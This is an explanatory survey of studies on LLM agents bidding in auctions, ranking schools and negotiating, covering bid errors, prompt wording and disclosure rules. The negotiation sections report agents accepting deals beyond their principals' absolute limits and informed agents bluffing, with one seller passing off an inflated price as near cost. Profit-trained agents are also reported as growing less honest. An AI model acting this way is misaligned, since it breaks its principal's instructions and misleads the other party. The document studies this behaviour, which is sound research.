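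In 2022, Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan studied a related problem in which people tell learning algorithms what an item is worth to them, and the algorithms bid against each other repeatedly. In second-price auctions, a person can gain by giving her own algorithm a false value, while in first-price auctions, giving it the true value is a dominant strategy. This reverses the usual ranking of the two formats, because the algorithms respond to past payoffs and a losing bid earns nothing whether or not it was honest.

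These results concern numerical algorithms, so they are not evidence about LLM agents, but an LLM agent that trusts a supplier because its last 30 orders went well is open to the same scheme. A seller who can rent the same model can also rehearse against it thousands of times before the real negotiation, which would be impossible with a human buyer.

### A model built for LLM agents

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (May 2026) tries to capture the weaknesses of LLM agents in a single model. Each agent has a lookahead *k*, an error rate ε, and a function that maps each prompt to a probability distribution over valuations. The agent evaluates situations correctly up to *k* steps ahead but may misjudge those beyond that. Within this horizon, it departs from the best available choice with probability at most ε. Few other models let valuations depend on the prompt, but the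 framing experiments give good reason to include this dependence.

Guo's main negative claim is that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, fails for such agents. VCG extends the second-price auction to many items. It picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the harm that her presence does to the others:

payment = others' value without her − others' value with her

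According to the thesis, there is always some assignment of prompts for which an honest report is not a dominant strategy. But the payment formula in the proof has its two terms in the wrong order. In a single-item auction with bids of 30 and 20, the formula gives a payment of 0 − 20 = −20, so the winner would receive 20 instead of paying it. Anyone would exaggerate under that rule, with or without prompts.

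The argument fails once the sign is corrected. A participant's payoff is then her own value plus the others' reported value, minus an amount she can't influence. VCG maximises this sum if she reports the value she has at that moment, so she can't gain by reporting the value she would have had under another prompt. Prompt-dependent values can still cost the principal money, as when a change of wording lowered a bid from 30 to 24, but no payment rule can correct that.

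The positive claim is that obviously strategy-proof rules within the agent's lookahead keep departures from honest play below ε₁ + ε₂. Here ε₁ is the rate of ordinary errors, and ε₂ is the probability that a change of prompt reverses a choice. Guo bounds the latter by

ε₂ ≤ *T*σ²/δ²

where *T* is the number of decisions, σ measures how much prompts shift the agent's valuation, and δ is the smallest margin by which the honest action wins. This part has a sensible core, since rules with wide margins and few decisions leave less room for wording to matter. As the thesis acknowledges, it offers no protection against an adversary who can shift valuations without limit.

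The treatment of ordinary errors is weaker. Guo multiplies prompt reversals by the number of decisions but counts ε₁ only once. If ε₁ is an error rate per decision, as the thesis's reference to one in six actions suggests, it also has to accumulate across decisions. At the 13.8% rate given for GPT-4, an agent that makes ten decisions has about a 77% chance of making at least one error. The model also counts errors without measuring their consequences, so bidding 29 instead of 30 counts as much as bidding 300.

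The numbers come from 500 games played by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, with a lookahead of two steps. The combined rates range from 12.7% for Claude 3 Opus to 22.0% for Mixtral. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and Guo calls the measurements illustrative. The measurements also don't entirely fit the theory. The recommended design, with at most ten decisions and σ/δ no higher than 0.05, should keep prompt reversals below 2.5%, but the reported rates are 3.1% for Llama and 2.7% for Mixtral.

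Error rates from general games also seem to predict behavior in auctions poorly. If an agent had a 13.8% chance of leaving a clock auction by mistake at each 50-cent step, it would last about seven steps on average and leave before the price reached $4. In the clock auctions run by Zhu and colleagues, which used 50-cent steps and values of up to $49, GPT-4o left on average within about 50 cents of its value.

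## Experiments with auctions and school matching

Error rates from other games are a poor guide to bidding, so a designer has to watch agents bid. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, last updated September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues made a broad comparison across auction formats to find out whether language models can stand in for people in auction experiments. The same bids also show how the models might perform as agents.

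### One habit in every format

In each auction, three copies of the same model competed once, with instructions to maximise expected profit. Shah's team measured how far each bid was from the theoretical bid. In second-price and clock auctions with private values, the theoretical bid is the bidder's value. In the first-price auction, where each value was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 49, it is two thirds of the value. The table gives the average distance as a percentage of the average theoretical bid.

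| Format | People | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 27.6 | 38.2 |
| Second-price | 5.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.7 | 53.1 |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5 | – | – | 5.7 | 0.8 | – |
| Closed clock, related values | 5.8 | – | 1.3 | – | 0.5 | – |

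When values are related, a bidder with a high value tends to face rivals with high values, but she still knows her own value. Bidders can see when others leave in an open clock auction but not in a closed one. A dash means there were fewer than ten usable bids. The figures for people are reconstructions because the original experiments published averages and frequencies but rarely individual bids.

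People and models often err in opposite directions. In the classic experiment on second-price auctions, 67% of human bids were above value and only 6% were below. Among bids that missed the value by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's were too low, as were 94% of Llama's and all of Gemini's. Only Claude usually erred upwards, as people do. Underbidding in a second-price auction loses items that the principal should have won and reduces the seller's revenue.

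In first-price auctions, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini mostly bid too much. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o bid on average 82% of its value in first-price auctions and 88% in both second-price and third-price auctions. In theory, with three bidders, it should have bid 67%, 100% and 200%. Whatever the payment rule, about two thirds of GPT-4o's written plans were to bid somewhat below its value. This habit explains why it bid too much in first-price auctions and too little in the other two formats.

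The ranking of auction formats by difficulty carries over from people to models much better than the errors themselves do. In eight of the ten possible pairs of the table's five private-value formats, GPT-4o did worse in the same format as people did. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o all did worse in first-price than in second-price auctions, and all did better with a clock wherever there were enough bids to tell. Human experiments are therefore a fair guide to which of two formats will be harder for such models, but not for Llama, which had the order reversed. GPT-5-mini's errors were too small to rank the formats.

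GPT-5-mini has no results for the clock auction because it stated the right strategy instead of completing the price-by-price procedure. In a real market, an agent that did this might end up with no valid bid. As a fallback, a platform running a clock auction could let agents name in advance the price at which they would drop out.

### When nobody knows what the item is worth

The near-perfect bids of GPT-5-mini all come from auctions in which the prompt stated the item's value. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only an estimate. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field, and each company's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 too low to 20 too high. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of *n* estimates is too high by an average of

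20 × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

which is 12 with four bidders and 15 with seven. The company with the highest estimate usually wins, so a bidder who ignores this will tend to win when she has overestimated the field. Economists call the resulting loss the winner's curse.

Shah and colleagues varied the number of bidders in common-value auctions between copies of GPT-4o.

| Bidders | Winner's average profit, first-price | Winners who made a profit | Winner's average profit, second-price | Winners who made a profit |
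|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

Human subjects also lose more when they have more rivals, and more under the first-price rule. All five models had larger errors in first-price than in second-price common-value auctions. For GPT-5-mini, the average error was 30% under the first-price rule and 15% under the second-price rule. (The paper describes its benchmark for these percentages in two different ways, so the profits in the table are better evidence.)

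The winner's curse is harder for a designer to address than underbidding in a private-value auction. Agents don't know the item's value to them, so she can't tell them that it is safe to bid it. The second-price rule improved GPT-4o's results with any number of bidders, but winners avoided a loss on average only when there were four or five. With human bidders, formats that reveal more information as the price rises also reduce the curse.

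*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek in common-value auctions against simulated bidders, some of which imitated human bidding while others played the equilibrium strategy. Both language models bid below their estimates of the item's value, but not far enough below when the estimates were high, so they suffered from the winner's curse. When the estimates were low, they didn't allow enough for the chance that the true value was higher.

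The equilibrium bid was not always the best reply to these aggressive bidders. One likely reason is that beating an aggressive rival suggests the item is worth less than beating a careful one would. If a rival bids close to its estimate and still loses, that estimate must have been low, so the item is probably worth less than the winner thought. A company that knows its competitors use such agents may therefore want to bid less than the equilibrium amount, and a seller who uses the equilibrium to forecast revenue will get the wrong figure.

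Feedback on past results reduced the winner's curse in this study. Shah's team, by contrast, ran 15 rounds of private-value auctions and found no improvement in GPT-4o's bids. The two results may be compatible, because a winner who has overpaid sees a loss in the record, while a bidder who bids below her value in a second-price auction usually sees either a gain or a profit of zero.

### Closing times

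Shah and colleagues also built a simplified version of eBay. Three GPT-4o agents used proxy bidding and could raise their maximum bids over ten periods. When the auction had a fixed end, the eventual winner made its last increase in the final period in 19 of 30 auctions (63%). Under a rule that extended the auction after a late change of leader, this happened in 2 of 30 (7%).

Historical data differ in the same direction between eBay, whose auctions had a fixed end, and Amazon's early auctions, which extended the deadline after a late bid. A late bid in a fixed-end auction leaves rivals no time to respond. An extension gives them that time, so bidders compete earlier. The extension rule could matter more for agents than for people if some agents answer within milliseconds and others need a minute to reason, but the experimental auctions ran in discrete turns and so did not test speed.

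### A clock instead of a sealed bid

The September 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues is the most thorough test of whether simpler rules help LLM agents. It held the allocation rule fixed and changed how agents took part. Zhu, Shah and David Parkes also worked on the comparison of formats, which used three of the same models, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. Each of the three bidders had a whole-dollar value from $0 to $49, with every amount equally likely. In the sealed version, they submitted second-price bids. In the clock version, the price rose in steps of 50 cents, and agents did not learn when the others left, so the clock gave them no additional information about their rivals.

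| Model | Average error, sealed bid | Average error, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Claude's sealed bids missed the value by about $2 in one direction or the other, but they were only about 50 cents too low on average because high and low bids partly cancelled out. Some sealed bids in the study were $10 to $20 away from the value, and errors this large mostly disappeared in the clock auction.

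That matters more than the change in the averages. Suppose a bidder values the item at $35 and her two rivals bid truthfully. A truthful bid earns her about $5.95 on average. Bidding $3.30 too low costs her about 15 cents, because the mistake rarely changes who wins, and when it does, she misses only a small gain. Bidding $15 too low costs her about $2.34, or nearly 40% of her expected gain. The clock therefore helps a principal mainly by protecting against occasional large mistakes.

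### Matching students to schools

The same team tested deferred acceptance with four students and four schools with one place each. Part of each school's value was the same for every student, so their preferences overlapped. The prompt also told each student which schools were popular, which is irrelevant to an honest ranking but might tempt an agent to strategise.

When agents submitted complete rankings, Claude put 6% of the pairs of schools in the wrong order, Gemini 8%, Gemma 3% and GPT-4o 1%. Zhu and colleagues then used priorities that allow an obviously strategy-proof version of the mechanism, in which agents answer a series of yes-or-no questions about a student's favourite remaining school. All four models had a recorded ranking error of zero in this version.

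The zero is an artefact of the measure, which counts pairs of schools ranked in the wrong order. Suppose a student prefers school *y* to school *w* but says "yes" when the procedure offers her *w*. She gets *w* and leaves, so the record contains only one school and no pairs. The software scored such cases as zero. The reconstructed ranking can also fail to show the error when a student wrongly says "no".

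The researchers went back to the logs and checked every answer against the student's true values.

| Model | Decisions with a real choice | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 194 | 16 (8.2%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 179 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 188 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 210 | 3 (1.4%) |

These rates cannot show whether the sequential version reduced errors, because one counts wrong answers to individual questions and the other counts wrongly ordered pairs. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) described the sequential results as "near-perfect play" in the May draft of *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents*, but withdrew that interpretation in the September version.

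Of the 19 errors, 16 were refusals of the student's favourite school. A refusal is safe under the rules only if it is honest, but the prompt may have encouraged these errors by making mistaken refusals look harmless. It stated that a refused school "remains available", although another student could take it before the next question.

Hoshino and colleagues tested complete rankings with newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 with its reasoning setting at "none". Five applicants competed for five places, and every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find. Under deferred acceptance, both models ranked truthfully more often than the human subjects in a comparable experiment, 45% to 55% of whom did so. The central procedures mostly gave better matches than free negotiation between the agents.

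Strategy-proofness did not reliably predict which procedure would work best. Two of the procedures are strategy-proof and always efficient for the applicants if they rank honestly. The first, which lets applicants choose in random order, gave an efficient result at least 99% of the time in every condition. The second, top trading cycles, did so less than half of the time in some conditions. In that procedure, each applicant points to her favourite place, each place points to the applicant with the highest priority, and every applicant in a closed loop gets the place she points to. The results probably differed because applicants can see more easily why honesty is safe when they choose in turn than when they trade priorities around a loop.

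Wording seems to have affected the results here too. Hoshino's team presented the same preferences as a job market, a high-school admission and a nursery allocation. The job-market version produced the lowest efficiency under both procedures. It also had the lowest rate of stable matches under deferred acceptance, at 86%.

### Changing only the words

A marketplace that must keep sealed bids or full rankings can still change how it explains them. Zhu and colleagues added various texts to the prompt without changing the rules or the form of the answer. The table gives averages over the four models. A dash means Zhu and colleagues did not run the test or did not give an average.

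| Added text | Average bid error | Wrongly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.67 | 4.2% |
| Lays out what can happen after each choice | −$1.13 | 1.7% |
| Explains why honesty is safe | −$1.53 | 0.2% |
| Asks what the others will do | −$3.04 | 5.1% |
| Asks what the others expect the agent to do | −$3.47 | 9.1% |
| Asks the agent to plan for one rejection | – | 7.8% |
| Asks the agent to plan for two rejections | – | 5.1% |
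| Tells the agent to be risk-averse | −$4.71 | 18.8% |
| Tells the agent to be risk-neutral | −$1.82 | – |
| Describes outcomes as gains | −$2.51 | – |
| Describes outcomes as losses | −$3.44 | – |

The most successful texts state facts about the rules. For auctions, one such text was "your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay". For matching, two short sentences explained that a rejection only sends the application to the next school on the list, and this removed nearly all the ranking errors. A platform can add such a sentence at almost no cost.

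Prompting agents to think harder about other participants usually made their choices worse. Under a strategy-proof rule, an agent's best choice doesn't depend on what others do, so such questions can only distract. Gemma's ranking error rose the most, from 2.6% to 14.3%, when the prompt asked what others expected of it, while Gemini's barely changed. The one prompt about rivals that helped told agents that all bidders were rational and asked which strategy they would all settle on, which directs attention to the best strategy instead of to predicting bids.

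Agents hardly changed their bids when another prompt had them consider the worst case for each one. One theoretical explanation is that in a sealed second-price auction, every bid at or below the item's value has the same worst case, a gain of zero. Worst-case reasoning can therefore discourage agents from bidding too much, but it gives them no reason to raise a low bid, and these agents mostly bid too little.

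The result for risk attitudes is the most troubling for principals. Caution should not change bids in this kind of auction, but the models bid $2 less on average when told to be risk-averse. When told to seek risk, Claude bid $8.40 above value. A client who tells an agent to "be careful" with her money might well cause the same error as the risk-averse instruction, and the payment rule would not correct it.

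Gain and loss wording had no consistent effect. Zhu's team tested five versions, including one that gave the agent an initial sum and described the price as a deduction from it. None had a statistically significant effect on the size of bid errors, but most worsened the rankings in school matching. Framing has large effects on simpler choices, so the auction result is mildly reassuring for auctions with stated values. Every prompt gave the value as a number, so the result doesn't show how an agent would bid if it had to work out the value from a loaded description.

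Shah and colleagues tried a more modest change, describing the sealed bid as the price at which the agent would drop out of a clock auction as the price rose. This cut GPT-4o's average error from 11.8% to 6.2% and Gemma's from 26.3% to 13.5%, but raised Gemini's from 5.0% to 9.3%. Claude's error fell slightly, but the share of its bids within 2% of value dropped from 28% to 7%. Changing the description apparently can't replace running an actual clock auction.

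### Better bids without better reasons

Each agent wrote a short plan before it bid. Zhu and colleagues searched 21,990 of these plans for signs of strategic understanding, such as a correct statement of the payment rule or an explanation of why an honest bid is safe.

| Added text | Plans with the relevant language | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why honesty is safe | 0% before, 0% after | $3.20 before, $1.95 after |
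| Lays out what can happen | 33.0% before, 32.7% after | $3.20 before, $1.29 after |
| Asks for the worst case | 2% before, 43% after | $3.24 before, $3.07 after |

The errors in this table are absolute values, so they are larger than the averages above. The two texts that improved bids barely changed the reasons the agents gave in their plans. None of the 600 plans repeated the safety argument that the agent had just read. The worst-case text changed what the agents wrote but not their bids.

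When an agent named an amount in its plan, it nearly always bid that amount. The errors therefore seem to arise when the agent picks a rule of thumb, and most often it picked one that suits a first-price auction. For instance, with a value of $34, GPT-4o wrote "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bid $33.90. A helpful text can lead an agent to a better rule of thumb without the agent writing down why the rule is better, especially in such a short plan.

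The clock auction results fit this explanation. Claude left the auction at prices about as close to its value when it stated the correct rule in its plan (27 cents away) as when it did not (43 cents away). In a clock auction, an agent can easily find the right action at each price even if it can't explain the strategy.

The method relied on keywords, and its results agreed only moderately with those of a second language model that sorted a sample of the plans into broad categories. It also could not detect computations that the models did not write down. But it does show that an operator choosing between two sets of instructions should compare the resulting bids rather than judge which explanations are more sensible.

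### Twenty comparisons

The evidence for the two helpful auction texts is weaker than the size of their effects suggests. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the text had no effect. It was 0.015 for the safety text and 0.017 for the layout of outcomes, both below the usual limit of 0.05. But the study compared 20 texts, and even if none of them had any effect, one would expect about one *p*-value below 0.05 by chance.

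Zhu and colleagues therefore also calculated *q*-values, which take the number of comparisons into account. The method sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by 20, and divides it by its rank. Three other texts had smaller *p*-values, so the two helpful texts rank fourth and fifth:

- safety text: 0.015 × 20/4 = 0.075
- layout of outcomes: 0.017 × 20/5 = 0.068

A result's *q*-value cannot exceed that of a result with a larger *p*-value, so the safety text's *q*-value is also 0.068. Both texts' *q*-values are now slightly above the 5% limit.

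The uncorrected values are justified because the researchers had designated these two texts and two others as their main comparisons. A sceptic who sees two successful texts among 20 attempts will prefer the corrected values. Errors became smaller in all four models, which supports the effects. But neither effect was statistically significant in a stricter test that treated each model as a single observation, though such a test is hard to pass with only four models. The correction covers only the texts added to sealed-bid auctions, so it does not weaken the clock result or the drop in ranking errors from 4.2% to 0.2%.

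### Stronger models

In an appendix, Zhu's team repeated the sealed-bid tests with four more capable models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Under the standard description of the auction, these models' bids differed from their values by an average of 3 cents, compared with about $3.20 for the older models, so there was almost no error left for the helpful texts to reduce.

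Simple formats and explanations therefore protect weak or cheap agents most. That is still useful, because market participants choose their own agents and many will choose cheap ones, so a marketplace can't assume that everyone has the best model.

However, some of the stronger models did worse when one of the texts described the second-price rule in different words, saying that the bidder faces a "price to win" equal to the highest bid among the others. Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid exactly its value before, now missed it by an average of $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from 12 cents to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected, and the older models' errors grew only slightly, from $3.20 to $3.55.

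Sonnet 5 often gave a correct derivation for the wrong auction. In 145 plans, it calculated the equilibrium of a first-price auction, where each of three bidders bids two thirds of their value. A human reader might find such a plan more convincing than GPT-4o's vague plan to keep a profit margin, although Sonnet 5's error is larger.

A platform should therefore test its exact wording on strong models too, and retest it when a new version comes out. Naming the format explicitly would also help. A phrase like "second-price auction" presumably leads a model trained on the auction literature to the right textbook answer, whereas an unusual description means the model has to infer which auction it is in.

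### Cheap agents and their operators

Even closely related models can differ sharply under the same rule. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports 30 trials each of two small Llama models in a strategy-proof auction. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equaled its value of 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B bid between 75 and 100, and its bid equaled its value only once. The bidder with the highest value won the item in all 60 trials, so measuring only efficiency would have missed the difference.

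In the first run, Llama 4 Scout looked less truthful because of a software error. The model numbered the steps of its reasoning, and the program that read its answers took the first number as the bid. In a live market, the same error would turn a bid of 90 into a bid of 1. Making a mechanism safe for LLM agents includes requiring a strict bid format and asking each agent to confirm the bid the platform has recorded.

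*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, November 2026) studied first-price bidding without its hardest part, guessing rivals' bids. Six small open reasoning models received the item's value and a list of five or seven possible bids, each with its estimated chance of winning. They only had to pick the bid with the highest expected profit. For example, if an item is worth 30, and bids of 15, 20 and 25 win with chances of 40%, 70% and 85%, the expected profits are 6, 7 and 4.25, so the best bid is 20.

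The researchers based the chances of winning on eBay's closing prices for handheld computers, games consoles and watches. They first limited the models to 768 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one). With this limit, wrong answers cost the bidders 7% to 17% of the profit that a simple calculator would have earned. In all but one model, errors came more often from running out of tokens or ignoring the model's own calculations than from bad arithmetic. The wrong answers tended to be the highest bid on the list. In one case, Qwen3-4B calculated that the first option was best, ran out of tokens while working on the fifth, and answered with the third, which was the highest bid.

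Much of this loss came from the operator's settings. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the five models that Khaleti's team retested closed 91% to 100% of the gap between bidding without reasoning and bidding with the calculator. For four of them, the reasoning cost about one cent per decision or less, while the best bid earned at least $1.75 on average in every scenario. Phi-4-mini also did much better when the software marked the end of the model's reasoning before asking for the bid.

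A simple check recovered most of the loss that remained under the tight limit. A program read the expected profits in the model's reasoning and flagged the chosen bid if another had a higher expected profit. Replacing the flagged bids with the calculator's choice raised the share of the gap that the models closed from 42–85% to 84–100%. Checking an agent's numbers seems more useful than judging its explanations, at least when the task has a computable answer.

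### What happens at higher stakes

None of these experiments repeated the same auction with larger amounts of money. Values in the main auction studies stopped at $49, and no such study has yet tested the strongest models of December 2026. The eBay data suggest that models may do worse when more money is at stake. Khaleti and colleagues found that, under the tight limit, the models closed 42% to 85% of the gap when every decision counted equally, but only 25% to 75% when decisions were weighted by dollars, which made the expensive Cartier watches count most. But watches and games consoles differ in more than price, so the stakes may not be the cause.

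Several leading models become more cautious with gambles as the sums grow. In theory, this should not change their bids in a second-price auction with known values, but the older models bid less when Zhu and colleagues gave them a risk-averse persona. If large sums have the same effect on an agent as that persona, the second-price rule will protect its principal less than theory predicts. An experimenter could test this by running the same auction with values of $50, $50,000 and $50 million.

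## Experiments with negotiation

In these auction and matching experiments, each agent gave one kind of answer, such as a bid or a ranking, and the rules determined the outcome. In a negotiation, agents also choose when to make an offer, what to say about it and when to walk away. Some people already delegate negotiation to AI agents, as in Anthropic's Project Deal, where Claude agents haggled over employees' belongings.

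In open-ended bargaining, the best strategy depends on what the other side does. Suppose a seller would accept 40 or more for an item and a buyer would pay up to 60. The seller should hold out for 59 if the buyer gives in to pressure, but accept 41 if he is about to leave. She can't tell which kind of buyer she faces, so a designer has no equivalent of the short safety text that removed nearly all the ranking errors in school matching.

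Free text adds to the difficulty because every message from the other side becomes part of the agent's prompt. The other side can bluff about its costs, or open with an extreme price to try to anchor the agent, pulling its later judgments towards that number. In a sealed-bid auction, by contrast, a rival would have to go outside the rules to influence the agent, for example by planting a review.

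A negotiator's limit price is the lowest a seller may accept or the highest a buyer may pay. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) examines whether an agent keeps to its limit, how much it earns, and how much of the available gain the two sides realise together. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If the seller's limit is 40 and the buyer's is 60, prices of 41 and 59 both respect the limits and realise the full gain of 20, but the seller earns 1 at a price of 41 and 19 at a price of 59.

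### Haggling over one item

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over a single item. The researchers tested ten seller costs and ten buyer values, both ranging from $1,000 to $1,900, and ran each of the 100 combinations ten times. Neither agent knew the other's figure. The agents took turns and could only make an offer or counteroffer, accept, reject, or say they were leaving.

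When the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost, the agents reached a deal 92% of the time and captured 93% of the possible gains. Perfectly strategic traders with uniformly distributed values would capture at most about 84% without a subsidy. The 93% and 84% figures come from different settings, but the agents probably did better partly because they conceded more readily than such traders would. Conceding readily raises the total gain, but it lets a tougher opponent take a larger share.

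The agents also made deals in about 5% of the cases where the cost exceeded the value, so at least one of them had broken its limit. When the value was $1,800 and the cost was $1,900, they did this in four of ten conversations. The prompt had repeated that the limit was absolute, because agents in earlier trials had treated it as a target. Some still accepted a bad price because it was "close to" the limit.

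Deng's team also measured patience, using a result that Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982. If both sides know each other's limits and the seller makes the first offer, her share of the gain should be

(1 − δ_b) / (1 − δ_s δ_b)

where δ_b and δ_s measure how much the buyer and the seller value a deal one round later, compared with the same deal now. Under the standard prompt, sellers got about 63% of the gain when the stakes were wide enough for the share to settle, which implies a δ of 0.59 for both sides. When the prompt told both agents that they were busy and wanted to close quickly, the sellers' share rose to about 78%, which implies a δ of 0.28. By the same formula, a hurried buyer who faced a patient seller would keep only about 14% of the gain. A principal who tells her agent that she is in a hurry may therefore pay a lot for that remark.

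### First offers and round numbers

Newer models still seem to depend heavily on the opening price. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each bargain with a copy of itself in 100 games. The seller's cost was between 20 and 40 and the buyer's value between 60 and 80. Ríos and his co-authors expressed the opening and final prices as shares of the gap between cost and value, and found rank correlations of 0.91 for Gemini and 0.78 for Claude. (A correlation of 1 would mean that a higher opening always went with a higher final price.)

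These correlations probably overstate the anchoring. Suppose every game opened at 60 and closed at 50, whatever the cost and value. With a cost of 20 and a value of 60, the opening and final shares would be 1.00 and 0.75. With a cost of 40 and a value of 80, they would be 0.50 and 0.25. The two shares would be correlated even though the opening price had no influence on the final price. An experimenter could separate anchoring from this effect by choosing the opening price at random.

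The sellers did in fact favour a few familiar prices. Whatever their cost, they often opened at 50 or another multiple of 5. This has one advantage, since an opening of 50 tells the buyer little about whether the cost is 22 or 38. But a seller with a cost of 38 has then given up any gain above 12 before the buyer has said anything, and a buyer who has met the same model before can see the opening coming. (Simulated marketplaces have a different problem with first offers, which is that agents tend to take whichever one arrives first.)

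### Bluffing

Bluffing does little against an opponent that knows the truth, so experimenters vary what each side knows. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of five models bargain over groceries such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, the buyer and the seller simultaneously named a price and sent a message. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Each model played 320 games. In some, one side knew both limit prices, while the other knew only the range its opponent's limit fell in.

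Theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gain. The opposite happened with all five models.

| Model | Share of an uninformed buyer | Share of an uninformed seller |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

When both sides knew everything, they split the gain almost equally. When only one side did, Miceli-Barone and his co-authors think that the uninformed side set an ambitious anchor and the informed side moved towards it. For example, an uninformed buyer may open at $1.20 for rice that cost the seller $1.80, because $1.20 is the lowest cost he thinks possible. A buyer who knew the cost would have less reason to open so low.

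The informed agents did try to mislead. GPT-5.2 read every conversation, knowing both sides' true limits, and rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helping the opponent at one's own expense), with 2 for withholding information without lying. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to "misleading but technically true". In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price just above its cost. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, scoring 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale, but the bluffs didn't get the informed side a better price. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models under test, so its ratings are better evidence of the general pattern than of small differences between models.

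Deng and colleagues found that information helped the seller. With impatient agents that knew both limits, the seller got about 78% of the gain, but it got only about half when it didn't know the buyer's value. The two experiments used different models, prompts and turn orders, so it is unclear which result would hold for today's agents, and neither supports relying on an agent's own ignorance to protect it.

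Miceli-Barone's team trained the small model Qwen3-8B to negotiate, rewarding it for its share of the gain. A trained buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gain. A trained seller moved it by 35% with one training method and 47% with another. With the second method, the average price ended above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. The trained agents' honesty scores fell by up to 0.72 points, although they were not explicitly rewarded for deception. When the team trained a single model to play both sides, it closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14 percentage points. A developer who trains a negotiating agent on profit alone should expect some of these effects.

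Miceli-Barone and his co-authors generated 4,561 scenarios with prices up to $10,000, but tested only ten of the cheapest, all involving groceries that cost less than $5. Their results therefore don't show how the same agents would bluff when negotiating over a car.

### How much to reveal

A platform can decide how much each agent learns about the others. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compared giving agents rough information, such as the order in which the other side ranks two goods, with giving them exact figures. The tests, run in November 2026, used ten recent models, each of which dealt with copies of itself. The settings included an exchange of two goods and a double auction, in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price and the rules paired the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.

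| Setting | Model | Gains with rough information | Gains with exact figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Exchange of goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Luna | 69% | 79% |
| Double auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Double auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Double auction | Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

Knowing each other's exact costs and values can help agents find a good trade, but it also shows each agent how much it could demand. If a seller with a cost of 40 knows that a buyer values the item at 90, the seller may ask for 80. If the buyer knows the seller's cost, the buyer may bid 50. In a one-round double auction, they then fail to trade and forgo a joint gain of 50.

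In bargaining over a single item, Erdogan's team scored each price *p* by

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

where *v* is the buyer's value and *c* the seller's cost. An equal split scores 1, a split of 90 to 10 scores 0.36, and failure to agree scores 0. In games of up to six messages, the rough information was only whether a profitable price existed. Moving from that to exact figures raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but cut Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. These are current models, so stronger reasoning hasn't made bargaining agents alike. A platform that picks a disclosure rule after testing one model may harm the users of another.

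### Agents of unequal strength

A weaker agent can lose money on every deal in a negotiation, whereas a cleverer rival can't exploit a bidder who reports her value honestly in a second-price auction with known private values. Ríos and colleagues had five models propose how to split a fixed sum, with several turns to agree. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made the first proposal, it kept an average of 73 units against a copy of itself and 83 against GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini kept only 58 when it made the first proposal to Gemini.

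General benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a model negotiates. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini score similarly on common benchmarks, but the smaller model did much worse when they bargained over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Performance also depended on the role, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best sellers but a poor buyer.

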